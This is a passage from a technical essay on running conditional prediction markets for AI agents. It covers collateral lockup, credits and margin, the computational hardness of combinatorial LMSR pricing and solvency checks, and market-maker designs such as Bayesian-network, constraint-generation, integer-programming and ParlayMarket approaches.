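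An operator can make even unrelated questions mutually exclusive by announcing 1,000 of them and drawing one at random to settle. Bets on the other 999 are cancelled, so one deposit can back bets on all 1,000. An agent without a deposit could buy branch credits instead. A credit that pays $1 if a given question is drawn is worth about a tenth of a cent, and a seller can offer it at close to that price because nobody knows more than the seller about a random draw. The seller can also back credits on all 1,000 questions with the same dollar.

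Credits on a real condition are harder to sell at a fair price because some buyers will know more about the government's plans than the seller does. If the seller protects itself by charging 12 cents for an A-token worth 10 cents, the agent that moves B given A from 50% to 80% pays $11.00 for its tokens and expects to get back $11.09, so its expected return falls from 21% to less than 1%.

### Lending to agents

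The operator could remove lockup entirely by letting agents bet on credit and billing an agent only if its condition holds and its bet loses. An honest agent would then trade until the price matched its belief, however unlikely the condition was.

Lending to an agent is a problem if the agent can't or won't cover its losses. Suppose A has a 10% chance, the price of B given A is 50%, and an agent believes 70%. The agent has $10 and the operator lends it the rest, with b = 100. If the agent moves the price to 70%, it expects to make $2.06, since it pays only $10 of its $51 loss if A happens and B doesn't. If it moves the price to 99%, it expects to make $4.48. An agent that believed 55% would make the same trade, so the operator can learn from the price only which side of 50% the agent's belief is on. By the first agent's own beliefs, the trade to 99% has a 3% chance of leaving an unpaid debt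 of $381, which costs the operator $11.44 on average.

If the operator requires enough collateral to rule this out, capital is locked up again. It could instead require less than the solvency rule calls for and accept a small risk. With the two unrelated conditions, a deposit of $91.63 falls short only when both bets lose. Under the agent's beliefs, covering that shortfall costs a lender less than 4 cents on average. But if the two conditions always held together and the two bets always lost together, it would cost $1.83, fifty times as much. A borrower that can walk away from its debts therefore does best by choosing bets that lose together.

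Exchanges are moving toward credit for large customers. In March 2026, a Kalshi affiliate received a licence that allows margin trading, meaning trading with less than the full deposit (Bloomberg Government, *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros*, 2026). Kalshi still needed its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to approve the rule changes. It asked for permission in September, leaving out bets on sports, culture and what public figures will say (Hoffman, *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*, 2026). Tupikova describes the request as covering a few large traders (*Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*, 2026).

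Kalshi's existing margin rules are for perpetual futures, which are contracts on an asset's price with no end date. Kalshi's *How Margin Works* explains that a customer can post $200 to get $1,000 of bitcoin exposure. If the price moves too far against the customer, Kalshi can close the position, and a default fund helps absorb losses beyond the deposit.

Closing positions early works poorly for bets on events, whose prices can jump to zero in one step. *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets* points out that with any contract that has a final payout, the loss can exceed the deposit, especially if trading stops before anyone can adjust the account. *Axient* (2026) reports that halting trade ahead of the result reduced forced sales in the last hour but not the bad debt from the final jump, because the debt was still outstanding when the result came in. Raising the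 required deposit as the danger grows can close out more positions that would have recovered than it saves from default, according to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026).

*Axient* proposes ending the loan before the result is known, selling the position if necessary. This protects the lender, but a borrower that has to sell before anyone knows whether B happened gets the market's last price instead of the payout. It should therefore forecast what other traders will pay, which defeats the purpose if the operator wants beliefs about B.

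A safer way to cut the cost of a deposit is to let it earn interest. *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that Kalshi's clearing house, which holds traders' deposits, set up a framework in November 2026 for accepting US government debt as margin. An agent that could post Treasury bills against conditional bets would keep the interest, which would narrow the no-trade band just as interest on a cash deposit does.

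### Choosing among the four

An operator can work through the options from the simplest to the riskiest:

1. Use full collateral if money is locked up only briefly or the condition is likely. For a bet that settles in a week, a required return of 5% a year makes the band only about one point wide, even when A has a 10% chance.
2. Add netting wherever the operator can compute the solvency check. It puts none of the operator's money at risk. Ask about A and not-A in the same market, so that a deposit for one branch also covers the other, and tell agents that they may need cash to close a netted bet.
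3. Use branch credits if A is unlikely and agents have few other bets to net against it. When the conditions exclude each other, one deposit can buy full credits under every condition. When there is only one condition, the operator can give agents A-tokens and bear the cost of lockup itself. If the questions need real research, it also has to raise b, because credits don't raise the expected profit.
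4. Lend only to agents whose owners have signed for the debt and could pay it, and keep each loan below what the operator could recover in court. An anonymous AI agent, whose owner can abandon the account and open another, should get no credit at all.

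## What is too hard to compute

To net an agent's bets safely, the operator has to find the joint outcome in which the agent loses the most. With fifty yes-or-no events, that means searching about a quadrillion outcomes. An LMSR market maker that sells shares on combinations has to account for the same outcomes when it sets prices.

Call e^(s_i/b) the weight of outcome i. The operator has three jobs:

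- To quote a price for an event, it adds up the weights of the outcomes in which the event happens and divides by the total of all the weights. The cost of a larger purchase follows from the price.
- To update after someone buys k shares, it multiplies the weight of every outcome in which the share pays by e^(k/b).
- To check solvency, it finds the outcome in which the agent's account is lowest.

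The operator can shift work between quoting and updating. If it only keeps a list of past trades, updating takes almost no time, but a quote may require going through every outcome. If it stores all the weights, it has to change many of them after each trade. The solvency check doesn't involve prices, so a different pricing rule wouldn't make it easier.

### Why exact prices are hard

Counting problems involve finding how many solutions exist, not just whether there is one. An example is counting the ways to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Computer scientists call the class of such problems #P (pronounced "sharp P"). A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-hard problem, and most researchers think there isn't one.

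Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, a computer can quickly tell whether any outcome satisfies every clause in a list where each clause joins two events with "or", such as "A or B" and "not A or C". But counting the outcomes that satisfy every clause is #P-hard.

Chen and colleagues proved that an LMSR market maker that sells these "or" shares would have to do this counting. Suppose there are M events and k clauses, and traders buy b ln(2^M) shares of each clause. Each true clause then multiplies an outcome's weight by 2^M, so an outcome that makes every clause true has weight 2^(kM), and any other outcome has weight at most 2^((k−1)M). Since there are only 2^M outcomes, those that miss a clause normally weigh less in total than one that makes every clause true. Dividing the total weight by 2^(kM) and rounding down therefore gives the count.

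The clauses "A or B" and "not A or C", where C is again that the governing party wins the next election, involve three events, so the method multiplies the weight by 8 for each true clause. At b = 100, this takes 208 shares of each clause.

| Outcomes | "A or B" | "not A or C" | Weight of each | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and C, with or without B | True | True | 64 | 128 |
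| A and not C, with or without B | True | False | 8 | 16 |
| B and not A, with or without C | True | True | 64 | 128 |
| Neither A nor B, with or without C | False | True | 8 | 16 |

The total is 288, and 288/64 = 4.5, which rounds down to 4. Four outcomes do make both clauses true.

The operator can't avoid the problem by hiding the weights, because traders can calculate the total weight from their bill. The two purchases cost 100 ln(288/8), or $358.35. Traders can also calculate the total from price quotes. The first purchase raises the price of "A or B" from 75 to 96 cents, so the total weight after it is 8 × 8 × 75/96 = 50. The second raises "not A or C" from 68 to 94.4 cents, and the same calculation gives 288. A market maker that could quickly quote exact prices, or exact bills, could therefore count quickly.

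The published formula fails in one corner case. In every outcome, exactly three of the four clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" are true. Each of the four outcomes then has weight 64, for a total of 256, so the formula gives 256/4⁴ = 1, although the correct count is zero. The theorem still holds, because buying b ln(2^(M+1)) shares of each clause fixes the error.

The result also covers "and" shares, because selling an "A and B" share is equivalent to buying a "not A or not B" share, apart from a fixed dollar that the agent gets in every outcome.

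### Prices to the nearest cent

The counting argument requires prices with many digits, but an operator might accept prices accurate to within a cent. In the worst case, those approximate prices are also hard to compute.

If traders buy b ln(2^(M+7)) shares of each clause, the outcomes that make the most clauses true together have more than 99% of the probability. If the market maker then quotes 50 cents or more for event A, at least one of these outcomes must include A, and if it quotes less, at least one must include not-A. A trader can buy enough shares of that side to make it practically certain, then ask for the price of B and repeat the process through all the events. After M quotes, the trader has found one of these outcomes.

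Finding such an outcome is the MAX-2-SAT problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method for it could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

### Conditional bets already contain the hard case

An operator that only wants conditional beliefs can't avoid this difficulty by not selling "and" and "or" shares, because agents can build "and" shares from simpler bets. In the earlier example with b = 100, an agent that moved the probability of B given A from 50% to 80% handed over 91.63 A-tokens and received 138.63 "A and B" shares. If it had first bought those A-tokens from the same market maker, it would end up holding only the "A and B" shares.

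A market that accepts bets on single events, and on any event given any other, therefore sells "and" shares on every pair. A market that lists all 870 questions of the form "B if A" for thirty events is in the hard case, even though no bet involves more than two events. An operator can keep prices computable by restricting which pairs agents may link.

The market could also drop the market maker and only match agents with one another, which makes the computation easier for some bets. In a horse race, matching bets of the form "horse A finishes in position N" is easy, but Chen and colleagues showed that pricing the same bets with LMSR is #P-hard. Matching doesn't help with general combinations of yes-or-no events. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues summarise found that deciding whether a set of such orders contains an acceptable trade is also intractable, even when the auctioneer can partly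 fill orders.

### Checking solvency

An agent that has sold one share of each clause on a list owes $1 for every clause that comes true. The most it can owe is therefore the largest number of clauses that can be true together, and computing that number is the MAX-2-SAT problem again.

Exactly three of the four clauses on A and B that can't all be true will come true whatever happens, so an agent that has sold all four owes exactly $3. If it sold them at 75 cents each, it has already received $3 and needs no deposit. An exchange that looked at each sale separately would require a deposit of 25 cents on each, or $1 in total, even though the position can't lose money. The most an agent could owe is easy to work out for four clauses, but no known method always does so quickly for 400 clauses on 100 events.

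A single outcome in which an agent's account falls below zero proves it insolvent, but proving it solvent means ruling out every such outcome. If the operator overestimates the worst loss, the agent locks up more money than it needs to and its no-trade band widens, but if the operator underestimates it, somebody may not get paid. An operator that can't finish the check should therefore round the deposit up, and it can always fall back on the sum of the deposits for the separate bets.

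In practice, the check is often easier than pricing because only the events in the agent's own bets matter. If those bets involve ten events, there are 1,024 combinations of outcomes to check, even if the market lists a thousand events.

### Which shares allow shortcuts

A market can have a huge number of outcomes and still be easy to run if its shares are simple enough. *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (Hossain, Wang and Yu, 2024) gives the example of a market on the opening level of the S&P 500. If the level can be anything from 0 to 10,485.75 in steps of 0.01, there are 1,048,576 outcomes. Each share pays if the level falls in a particular interval.

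Running an LMSR market is equivalent to a problem in computational geometry called range query with range update. The problem involves n points, each with a weight. One operation computes the total weight in a region, and the other multiplies every weight in a region by the same number. In the market, the points are outcomes, a purchase multiplies the weights in a region, and a price is the region's weight divided by the total weight of all points. A fast method for either problem gives a fast method for the other, with only a few extra steps per operation.

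For intervals, the operator can use a tree. With 16 outcomes, numbered 0 to 15, the tree stores the total weight of all 16, of each half, of each quarter, and so on down to single outcomes. To price a share that pays on outcomes 5 to 13, the program adds four stored totals, for 5, 6–7, 8–11 and 12–13. When an agent buys that share, the program multiplies those four totals by a factor and updates the larger blocks that contain them. It applies the factor to the smaller blocks inside them only when a later trade needs those blocks. With a million outcomes, the tree has about 20 levels, and each operation touches fewer than a hundred blocks.

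Whether a shortcut like this exists depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family of shares, which is the size of the largest group of outcomes that the family shatters. A family shatters a group if, for every subset of the group, some share pays on every outcome in that subset and on no other outcome in the group.

Intervals shatter the outcomes 3 and 8, because an interval can contain neither, either one, or both. They can't shatter 3, 5 and 8, because any interval that contains 3 and 8 also contains 5. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2, however many outcomes there are.

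For shares on single yes-or-no events, by contrast, the VC dimension keeps growing as the operator adds events. Suppose there are four events, and that only events 3 and 4 happen in one outcome and only events 2 and 4 happen in another. The share on event 1 pays in neither outcome, the share on event 2 only in the second, the share on event 3 only in the first, and the share on event 4 in both, so the four shares shatter the two outcomes. Eight events can shatter three outcomes, and sixteen can shatter four.

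Hossain and colleagues found that a bounded VC dimension separates the markets that have shortcuts from those that don't:

| Shares | Time per operation with n outcomes | Steps at about a million outcomes, ignoring constant factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals of one number | log n, and no method is faster | 20 |
| Boxes: intervals of d numbers at once | n^(1−1/d) | 1,024 for d = 2 |
| Thresholds on a weighted sum of d numbers | n^(1−1/d) | 1,024 for d = 2 |
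| Any family with bounded VC dimension | n^(1−ε) for some ε above zero | Depends on the family |
| Any family with unbounded VC dimension | At least proportional to n, if memory is also proportional to n | 1 million |

A shortcut in this sense only has to avoid going through every outcome, so it can still be slow. Sixty yes-or-no events have 2^60 possible joint outcomes, and a method that took only the square root of that many steps would still need about a billion steps per quote.

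### Single-event bets and the opening prices

By this criterion, a market that offers only shares on single yes-or-no events counts as slow, which seems wrong because an operator can easily run thirty separate markets.

In fact, if every outcome opens at the same price and agents bet only on single events, the weight of each outcome is the product of one factor for each event that happens in it. The price of event j is then

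e^(s_j/b) / (1 + e^(s_j/b)),

where s_j is the number of shares sold on event j. This is the price in a separate market, and the operator needs only M numbers to quote every price. The same is true for any opening prices under which the events are independent.

The lower bound still holds because Hossain and colleagues let the market open with any probability distribution over the outcomes, and writing down an arbitrary distribution over 2^M outcomes takes about 2^M numbers. The difficulty therefore comes from the opening prices, and an operator that opens with even prices doesn't face it.

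This also affects the claim that the paper's bound is stronger than Chen and colleagues' result for "or" shares. The bound may be stronger for a market with an arbitrary opening. But Chen and colleagues' proof starts with no shares sold, so it also covers an operator that opens with even prices. That makes their result more relevant to someone designing a market on conditional questions.

### Conditions that are numbers, and matrix multiplication

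Many conditional questions involve two numbers, such as how likely inflation is to be below 3% if unemployment is between 4% and 5%. The outcomes form a grid, with unemployment along one side and inflation along the other, and each share pays if the outcome falls in its rectangle. For an m-by-m grid, the method in the table takes about m steps per operation.

Hossain and colleagues explain that it would be hard to make this as fast as it is for intervals, because a market maker on such a grid can be used to multiply matrices. Suppose a small grid has weights 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 and 4 in its second. If we multiply the first column by 5 and the second by 6, the rows add up to 5 + 12 = 17 and 15 + 24 = 39. These sums are the first column of the product of the original matrix and any matrix whose first column is 5 and 6. To get the next column of the product, we undo the multiplications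 and repeat them with the next column of the second matrix.

In the market, each multiplication is a purchase or sale of a share on one column, and each row total comes from a price. Multiplying two m-by-m matrices takes m² price quotes and about 3m² trades. If each quote or trade took T steps, the whole product would take about 4m²T steps.

In 2024, the fastest known method for multiplying two m × m matrices took about m^2.37 steps, so Hossain and colleagues called a much faster market improbable. This was weak evidence because many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, in which case the difficulty of matrix multiplication would not have ruled out a very fast market.

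In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, with a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI's paper also shows that, for every m, multiplying two m-by-m matrices takes at least m^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. So 4m²T must grow at least as fast as m^(9/4), and T at least as fast as m^(1/4). Since the grid has n = m² outcomes, this is n^(1/8).

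A market on two numbers therefore can't match the log n speed of intervals as the grid grows, but the bound barely constrains grids of practical size. At a million outcomes, n^(1/8) is about 6, and it doesn't overtake log n until about 13 trillion outcomes. The best method in the table takes 1,024 steps at a million outcomes, so a much faster one could still exist.

Matrix multiplication can't narrow this gap further. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for multiplying integer matrices, with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4 but enormous constant factors. The true limit for markets may still be higher than n^(1/8), because a market maker has to answer each agent before the next trade arrives, whereas a matrix algorithm has all its input from the start.

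The bound applies to arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that give the exact product for any inputs. The trees described above fit this model because the shares that people trade, not the sizes of the weights, determine which weights the program adds and multiplies. The bound doesn't cover programs that round their weights or take different steps depending on how large the weights are, so the theorem doesn't rule out very fast approximate prices.

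The matrix argument also gives no bound when the condition has few possible values. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) shows that the exponent for multiplying an m-by-r matrix by an r-by-m matrix is 2, the lowest possible, as long as r is at most the square root of m. An operator with a short list of conditions can simply keep one interval tree for each. If it asks about inflation under each of ten possible policies, and inflation has a million possible values, each operation would touch fewer than a thousand blocks.

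Another way to reduce the computation is to change the pricing rule. Under the quadratic rule, a purchase adds to the weights in a region instead of multiplying them. Hossain and colleagues show that a market on a two-dimensional grid then takes about (log n)² steps per operation, or 400 at a million outcomes. But under that rule a bet on B given A can also change the probability of A, which the LMSR prevents. Their formula also gives invalid prices if trading continues after a price reaches zero. With two outcomes and b = 100, the price of one outcome falls to zero when traders have bought 200 shares of the other. Further purchases make it negative, so an operator using the unmodified formula would pay agents to take shares that can't lose money.

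### What hardness does not rule out

A #P-hardness proof shows that no method is fast on every set of trades, assuming that counting problems are as hard as researchers believe. It doesn't show that ordinary trades are hard to price, and the trades in Chen and colleagues' proof are unusual. With thirty events and b = 100, a trader has to buy 2,079 shares of each clause. If the first clause starts at 75 cents, these shares cost $2,051 and can earn a profit of at most $29. A trader who thought 75% was the right probability would expect to lose $491. Someone could still make these trades to slow the market down, but they would be paying the operator heavily to do it. It is an open question whether the conditional bets that AI agents make are close to these hard cases.

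For small markets, the operator can simply store every weight. Here is what that takes at eight bytes per weight, next to the operator's worst-case loss from an even start with b = 100:

| Yes-or-no events | Joint outcomes | Memory for the weights | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 kilobytes | $693 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 8.6 gigabytes | $2,079 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 8.8 terabytes | $2,773 |
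| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 9 petabytes | $3,466 |

At thirty events, an ordinary server can hold the whole table in memory and scan it in about a second, so it can quote exact prices on any combination. Each additional event doubles the memory and time but adds only $69 to the worst-case loss. Fifty events would need about a million times as much memory as thirty, even if the operator could easily afford the subsidy.

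## Market makers that handle many linked events

Market makers can avoid storing a weight for every joint outcome by limiting which events agents may link, by pricing related shares separately and then correcting the contradictions, or, in a recent design, by learning a compact model from the trades. Each approach involves tradeoffs. The two most important properties for an operator that wants conditional beliefs are that a bet on B given A costs nothing when A fails, and that the operator can still check that an agent's deposit covers its losses.

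### Limiting which events are linked

Suppose the policy (A) affects whether the country meets the target (B), and the target affects whether the governing party wins the next election (C). If the policy affects the election only through the target, the operator needs five numbers: the probability of A, the probability of B with and without A, and the probability of C with and without B. A chain of thirty such events needs 59 numbers instead of about a billion.

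A Bayesian network is a diagram of these direct links, with a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events pointing to it. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) shows one for 18 related forecasting questions on topics such as Arctic sea ice and sardine catches. The network holds about 1,500 probabilities, compared with more than 200 billion in a full table of joint outcomes.

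To compute prices, a program converts the network into a junction tree, which groups linked events into overlapping clusters and keeps a small table for each. The chain has two clusters, {A, B} and {B, C}, which share B. The price of any joint outcome is then

p(A, B, C) = p(A, B) × p(B, C) / p(B).

When an agent raises B given A from 50% to 80%, the program changes the {A, B} table, and the overall probability of B rises from 41% to 44%. In the other table, the program multiplies the entries where B happens by 44/41 and the rest by 56/59. If the governing party has a 60% chance of winning if the country meets the target and a 45% chance otherwise, its overall chance rises from about 51.2% to 51.6%. A full LMSR table would give exactly the same prices.

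Sun and colleagues showed that the operator can split each agent's account into the same clusters. An LMSR trade changes the account in each outcome by b ln(new price/old price). If the operator stores e^(account/b) instead of the account itself, the trade multiplies the stored number by new price/old price. A bet on B given A changes only the entries in which A happens, so the agent neither gains nor loses if A doesn't happen.

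The stored numbers can also be used to calculate how far an agent can move a price. At b = 100, an agent with $100 has a stored number of e, or 2.72, in every outcome, and it is solvent as long as none of these numbers falls below 1. If B given A costs 50 cents, the agent can therefore lower the price to 0.5/2.72 = 18 cents or raise it to 1 − 0.5/2.72 = 82 cents.

To find the worst outcome for an account with several bets, the program works along the tree. Suppose the agent moved both B given A and C given B from 50% to 80%, so that each bet gains $47.00 or loses $91.63 if its condition holds. For each value of B, the program finds the worst result of the second bet and adds it to the first:

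| What happens | Bet on B given A | Worst result of bet on C given B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | +$47.00 | −$91.63 | −$44.63 |
| A, not B | −$91.63 | $0 | −$91.63 |
| B, not A | $0 | −$91.63 | −$91.63 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

One deposit of $91.63 covers both bets, because the first can lose only if B fails, in which case the second is called off. For a chain of twenty such bets, checking every combination of the 21 events would mean going through about two million outcomes, while working along the chain takes fewer than a hundred additions.

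### Why the largest cluster sets the cost

With yes-or-no events, adding an event to a cluster doubles the size of its table, while adding a new cluster only adds another small table. The chain of thirty events has 29 tables of four entries each. If agents link every pair of the thirty events, the tree has a single cluster with over a billion entries. Cluster size depends on the pattern of links as well as their number. Four events linked in a ring need clusters of three, because a change can travel round the ring in both directions.

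Sun and colleagues timed price updates on random networks of 30 to 960 events. The total number of events made little difference. The program easily handled networks whose largest cluster had about 10 events, but it slowed noticeably when the largest cluster had 20. It rejects trades that arrive while it is updating prices, so slower updates also mean more rejected trades. In a simulated market on 37 events, where each update took 0.3 seconds, the program rejected 1.2% of trades at two trades a minute and 14.3% at thirty a minute. Sun and colleagues estimate that a queue would at least halve the rejections and that a faster programming language would reduce them further. But AI agents could easily trade more than thirty times a minute.

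The accounts can take more work than the prices, since every agent has its own account. Laskey and colleagues compared ways of storing accounts in simulated knockout tournaments with 16 to 64 teams, 30 traders and 240 trades. With 16 teams, giving each trader a copy of the whole tree took 5.4 times as long as building a small tree from only the events that the trader had bet on. With 64 teams, it took 11.5 times as long. The full copies also used four to eight times as much memory. A simpler method, which tries every combination of the events that appear in more than one of a trader's groups of bets, worked well for small tournaments, but with 64 teams it checked solvency more slowly than the full copies did.

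### When an agent wants a link that isn't there

An agent in the chain market might have a belief about C given A, but no cluster contains both events. Pennock and Xia worked out which shares leave a network's structure intact. Roughly, whether an event affects such a share's payoff can depend only on the events directly linked to that event. The "A and B" share meets this condition, but the "A and C" share doesn't, because C affects its payoff only if A happens, and the chain doesn't link A directly to C.

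One option is to accept the bet and store the closest prices that the chain allows. Sun and colleagues note that these prices keep each cluster's table correct. But this can lose almost all the information in the bet. Suppose A has a 10% chance, B has a 50% chance with the policy and 40% without it, and C has a 50% chance whatever happens to the other two. An agent raises C given A to 80%. The chain would then give C a probability of 53.1% if the government adopts the policy and 53.0% if it doesn't. The operator would learn that the governing party's chances have improved slightly, but almost nothing about the policy's effect on them.

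The SciCast market, described below, added the missing link instead. Because larger clusters take more computation, it required a minimum bet that grew with the size of the largest cluster. This makes sense computationally, but it brings back a capital distortion, since an agent with a small budget can't add a link however much it knows. Removing a link later is also difficult, because the prices must first imply that the two events are exactly independent given the other events, and no trader profits from moving prices to that point.

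DAGGRE and SciCast, two forecasting projects sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tried these methods with the public. DAGGRE asked about world events from October 2011 to May 2013 and added conditional trades in October 2012. More than 3,000 people made at least one forecast, but on an average day about 20 people made about 80 forecasts across about 100 open questions. SciCast, which asked about science and technology, opened in November 2013, and its software was designed for at least ten times as many questions and active forecasters as DAGGRE had.

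According to Laskey and colleagues, SciCast rarely needed its fallback for complicated accounts, which required a larger deposit than necessary, and it never had to remove a link. They report how the markets ran and how fast the software was, but not whether conditional trades made the forecasts more accurate. The computation also stayed manageable because people linked few events. A few AI agents with opinions on every pair of events could add the missing links within a day.

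### Pricing separately and repairing the contradictions

In *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (2012), Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock describe a market maker that lets agents trade on any combination of events. It runs a small LMSR for each event, one with four outcomes for each pair that agents trade, and one for each larger combination. It can quote any price immediately, but the prices may contradict one another. Intrade, an exchange that also ran its markets independently, could in principle have charged more for a bet that Mitt Romney would win the first five primaries, including Iowa, than for a bet that he would win Iowa.

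A second program looks for contradictory prices and corrects them. Suppose "A and B" costs 8 cents and "A and not B" costs 5, but the A-token costs 10. The market maker buys A-tokens from itself and sells itself the pair until the prices agree. These trades can't lose money, because an A-token pays the same as the pair in every outcome. Whatever they earn reduces the market maker's maximum loss by the same amount.

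The rules for larger combinations set upper and lower limits on their prices. For example, the price of "A or B or C" can't be less than the sum of the three single prices minus the sum of the three pair prices. It also can't be more than the sum of the single prices minus any two of the pair prices. Big combinations have too many of these rules to list, so the program uses constraint generation, in which it searches for a badly violated rule, enforces it, and searches again.

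Prices can be consistent for every pair of events and still contradict one another. Suppose the market lists three shares that pay $1 each, one if A and B differ, one if B and C differ, and one if A and C differ. If A, B and C are each priced at 50 cents, each of the three shares can cost $1 without contradicting the prices of its two events. But three yes-or-no events can't all differ from one another, so at most two of the shares can pay.

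Dudík and colleagues tested the method on more than 300,000 probability estimates that 16,000 people gave before the 2008 US presidential election. For each estimate, they simulated a trader with a fixed budget who bought until the price reached the estimate or the money ran out. On a ten-state subset, where they could also run an exact LMSR, the repaired markets clearly beat separate markets at all but the smallest budgets. The repaired markets also beat the exact LMSR on the squared-error score and did about as well on the logarithmic score. One reason was that the repairs pulled prices back after a trader with a large budget had pushed them too far, while the exact LMSR's prices stayed there until another trader moved them. The simulated traders had no cost of capital, so the test measures how well the prices combined estimates that traders were willing to act on.

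An agent can still bet on B given A and lose nothing if A fails, because it trades within the pair's own four-outcome market. But the repairs then change the price. In the policy example, suppose the markets for A, for B and for the pair all have the same b, and an agent raises B given A from 50% to 80%. The pair's prices now imply 44% for B, while the price in B's own market is still 41%. A full repair sets B at 42.5%, B given A at 79.0%, and A at 9.9% instead of 10%. The agent can trade again to restore the 80%, but it has to commit more money.

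Separate markets also cost the operator more. With b = 100 and a market for each of thirty events and each of their 435 pairs, the worst-case loss is about $62,400 before repairs, compared with $2,079 for the joint LMSR. An operator can reduce this loss by choosing a smaller b for the pairs, but that makes the markets for conditional questions less liquid.

### Removing every contradiction

In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) aim to remove the contradictions that remain after these repairs. An integer program is the problem of finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Commercial software solves many large integer programs quickly, but some take far too long.

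Their example is a basketball tournament in which Duke and Cornell would meet in the fifth round, so at most one of them can win five or more games. Suppose separate markets price five or more wins at 60 cents for each team. With the liquidity parameter b = 100, the market maker can sell 40.55 shares on each team into its own markets for $44.63 in total, which lowers both prices to 50 cents. At most one set of shares can pay out, for $40.55, so the market maker earns at least $4.08 whatever happens.

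The program does the same for thousands of shares at once:

1. It starts with a few possible outcomes and finds the mixture of them whose prices are closest to the current ones.
2. It asks the integer-programming software for another possible outcome that would bring the mixture closer still, and adds that outcome to the list.
3. It repeats this until moving to the mixture's prices would guarantee at least a chosen fraction of the available profit, and then makes the move.

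If a new trade interrupts the market maker early, it makes a move only if it has already found one that can't lose money. Otherwise, it leaves the prices alone.

Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 bets from Predictalot, a play-money market that Yahoo ran on the 2010 US college basketball tournament. The tournament has 63 games, so it has 2^63 joint outcomes, or about nine quintillion. The program had 30 minutes for each attempt, and it first finished within that limit after 45 games were over. From then on, its median improvement in log score over the simpler repairs was 38% across all the quantities in the market and 9% across the bets that traders actually bought. Over the whole tournament, the median improvements were 3.3% and 2.2%.

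With 18 games left, however, only 262,144 outcomes were still possible, few enough for an ordinary computer to price exactly with the LMSR, so the operator no longer needed the projection by the time it first succeeded. Better software and more computing time would presumably help. Another part of the method, which needs less computation, worked from the beginning. Before each projection, the program finds shares whose payoffs the finished games have already decided and fixes their prices at $0 or $1.

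The same software can check an agent's deposit, although Kroer and colleagues don't use it for this. Finding the possible outcome in which an account is lowest takes one integer program, while one projection may take hundreds. If the software runs out of time, the operator can allow the unknowns to be fractions. This makes the problem easy to solve and can only overstate the loss. An agent that had sold all three "differ" shares might then have to deposit $3 instead of $2, but everyone would still get paid.

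### Learning one number for each pair

Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, replace the table of outcomes with a model that has one parameter for each event and one for each pair. A parlay is a bet that pays only if several events all happen, like the "A and B" share. The model gives each outcome the weight

e^(sum of θ_i for every event i that happens + sum of W_ij for every pair i, j that both happen).

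With one parameter per event and one per pair of events, thirty events need 30 + 435 = 465 parameters. If A and B are the only events, the pair's parameter W is the logarithm of the ratio of B's odds when A happens to its odds when A doesn't. If B has an 80% chance given A and a 40% chance otherwise, the odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3. Their ratio is 6, so W = ln 6 ≈ 1.8. If A made no difference to B, W would be zero.

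The market maker treats the price each trader moves to as a noisy estimate of the truth, and shifts all the model's parameters slightly to reduce its error. Suppose a trader raises "A and B" from 5 to 8 cents when the model's probability of B given A is 50%. With the step size of 0.2 that Rana and colleagues use in their simulations, the model's probability of "A and B" rises from 5.00% to 5.07%, B given A from 50% to 50.2%, and A from 10% to 10.08%. The program then adjusts the prices of related shares, including ones nobody has traded.

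A model of pairs can't represent every conditional belief. Suppose two policies each have a 50% chance of adoption, independently, and the country will meet its target if the government adopts exactly one of them and miss it otherwise. Knowing whether the government adopted one policy doesn't change the probability of meeting the target, so all the pair parameters are zero. The model therefore gives the target a 50% chance even if the government adopts both policies, when the correct probability is zero.

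Prices are also hard to compute despite the small number of parameters, because an exact price requires a sum over all the outcomes. For large markets, Rana and colleagues use loopy belief propagation, which passes messages between linked events until the values stabilize. This is fast, but the prices are approximate and can be slightly inconsistent with one another.

In simulations with four to nine events, informed traders bought and sold every possible combination. ParlayMarket's total loss stayed near 0.15 per round as events were added, while separate LMSR markets lost about 2.24 per round with nine events. The loss per listed share, which Rana and colleagues emphasise, halved with each added event only because the number of shares doubled while the total loss stayed about the same.

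The ranking reversed when informed traders bet only on single events, with ParlayMarket losing up to about 0.18 per round against 0.02 to 0.06 for the alternatives tested. Single-event prices provide very little information about how events are linked, so the model could not learn the pair parameters well and mispriced the combinations.

ParlayMarket's compact model reduces the capital the operator needs, but not the cash agents must lock up. This lockup is a serious problem for conditional questions because it often keeps agents from trading on unlikely conditions, and the model then has only single-event trades to learn from. An operator that uses ParlayMarket therefore needs to deal with lockup first, for example by giving agents A-tokens.

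### Must the loss grow with the number of pairs?

Rana and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that ParlayMarket's learning cost grows no faster than the square of the number of events, M. They also argue that no market maker can do better in the worst case. Each of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs could be linked positively or negatively, independently of the others. Until traders reveal the direction of a link, the market maker misprices that pair and loses an amount proportional to b.

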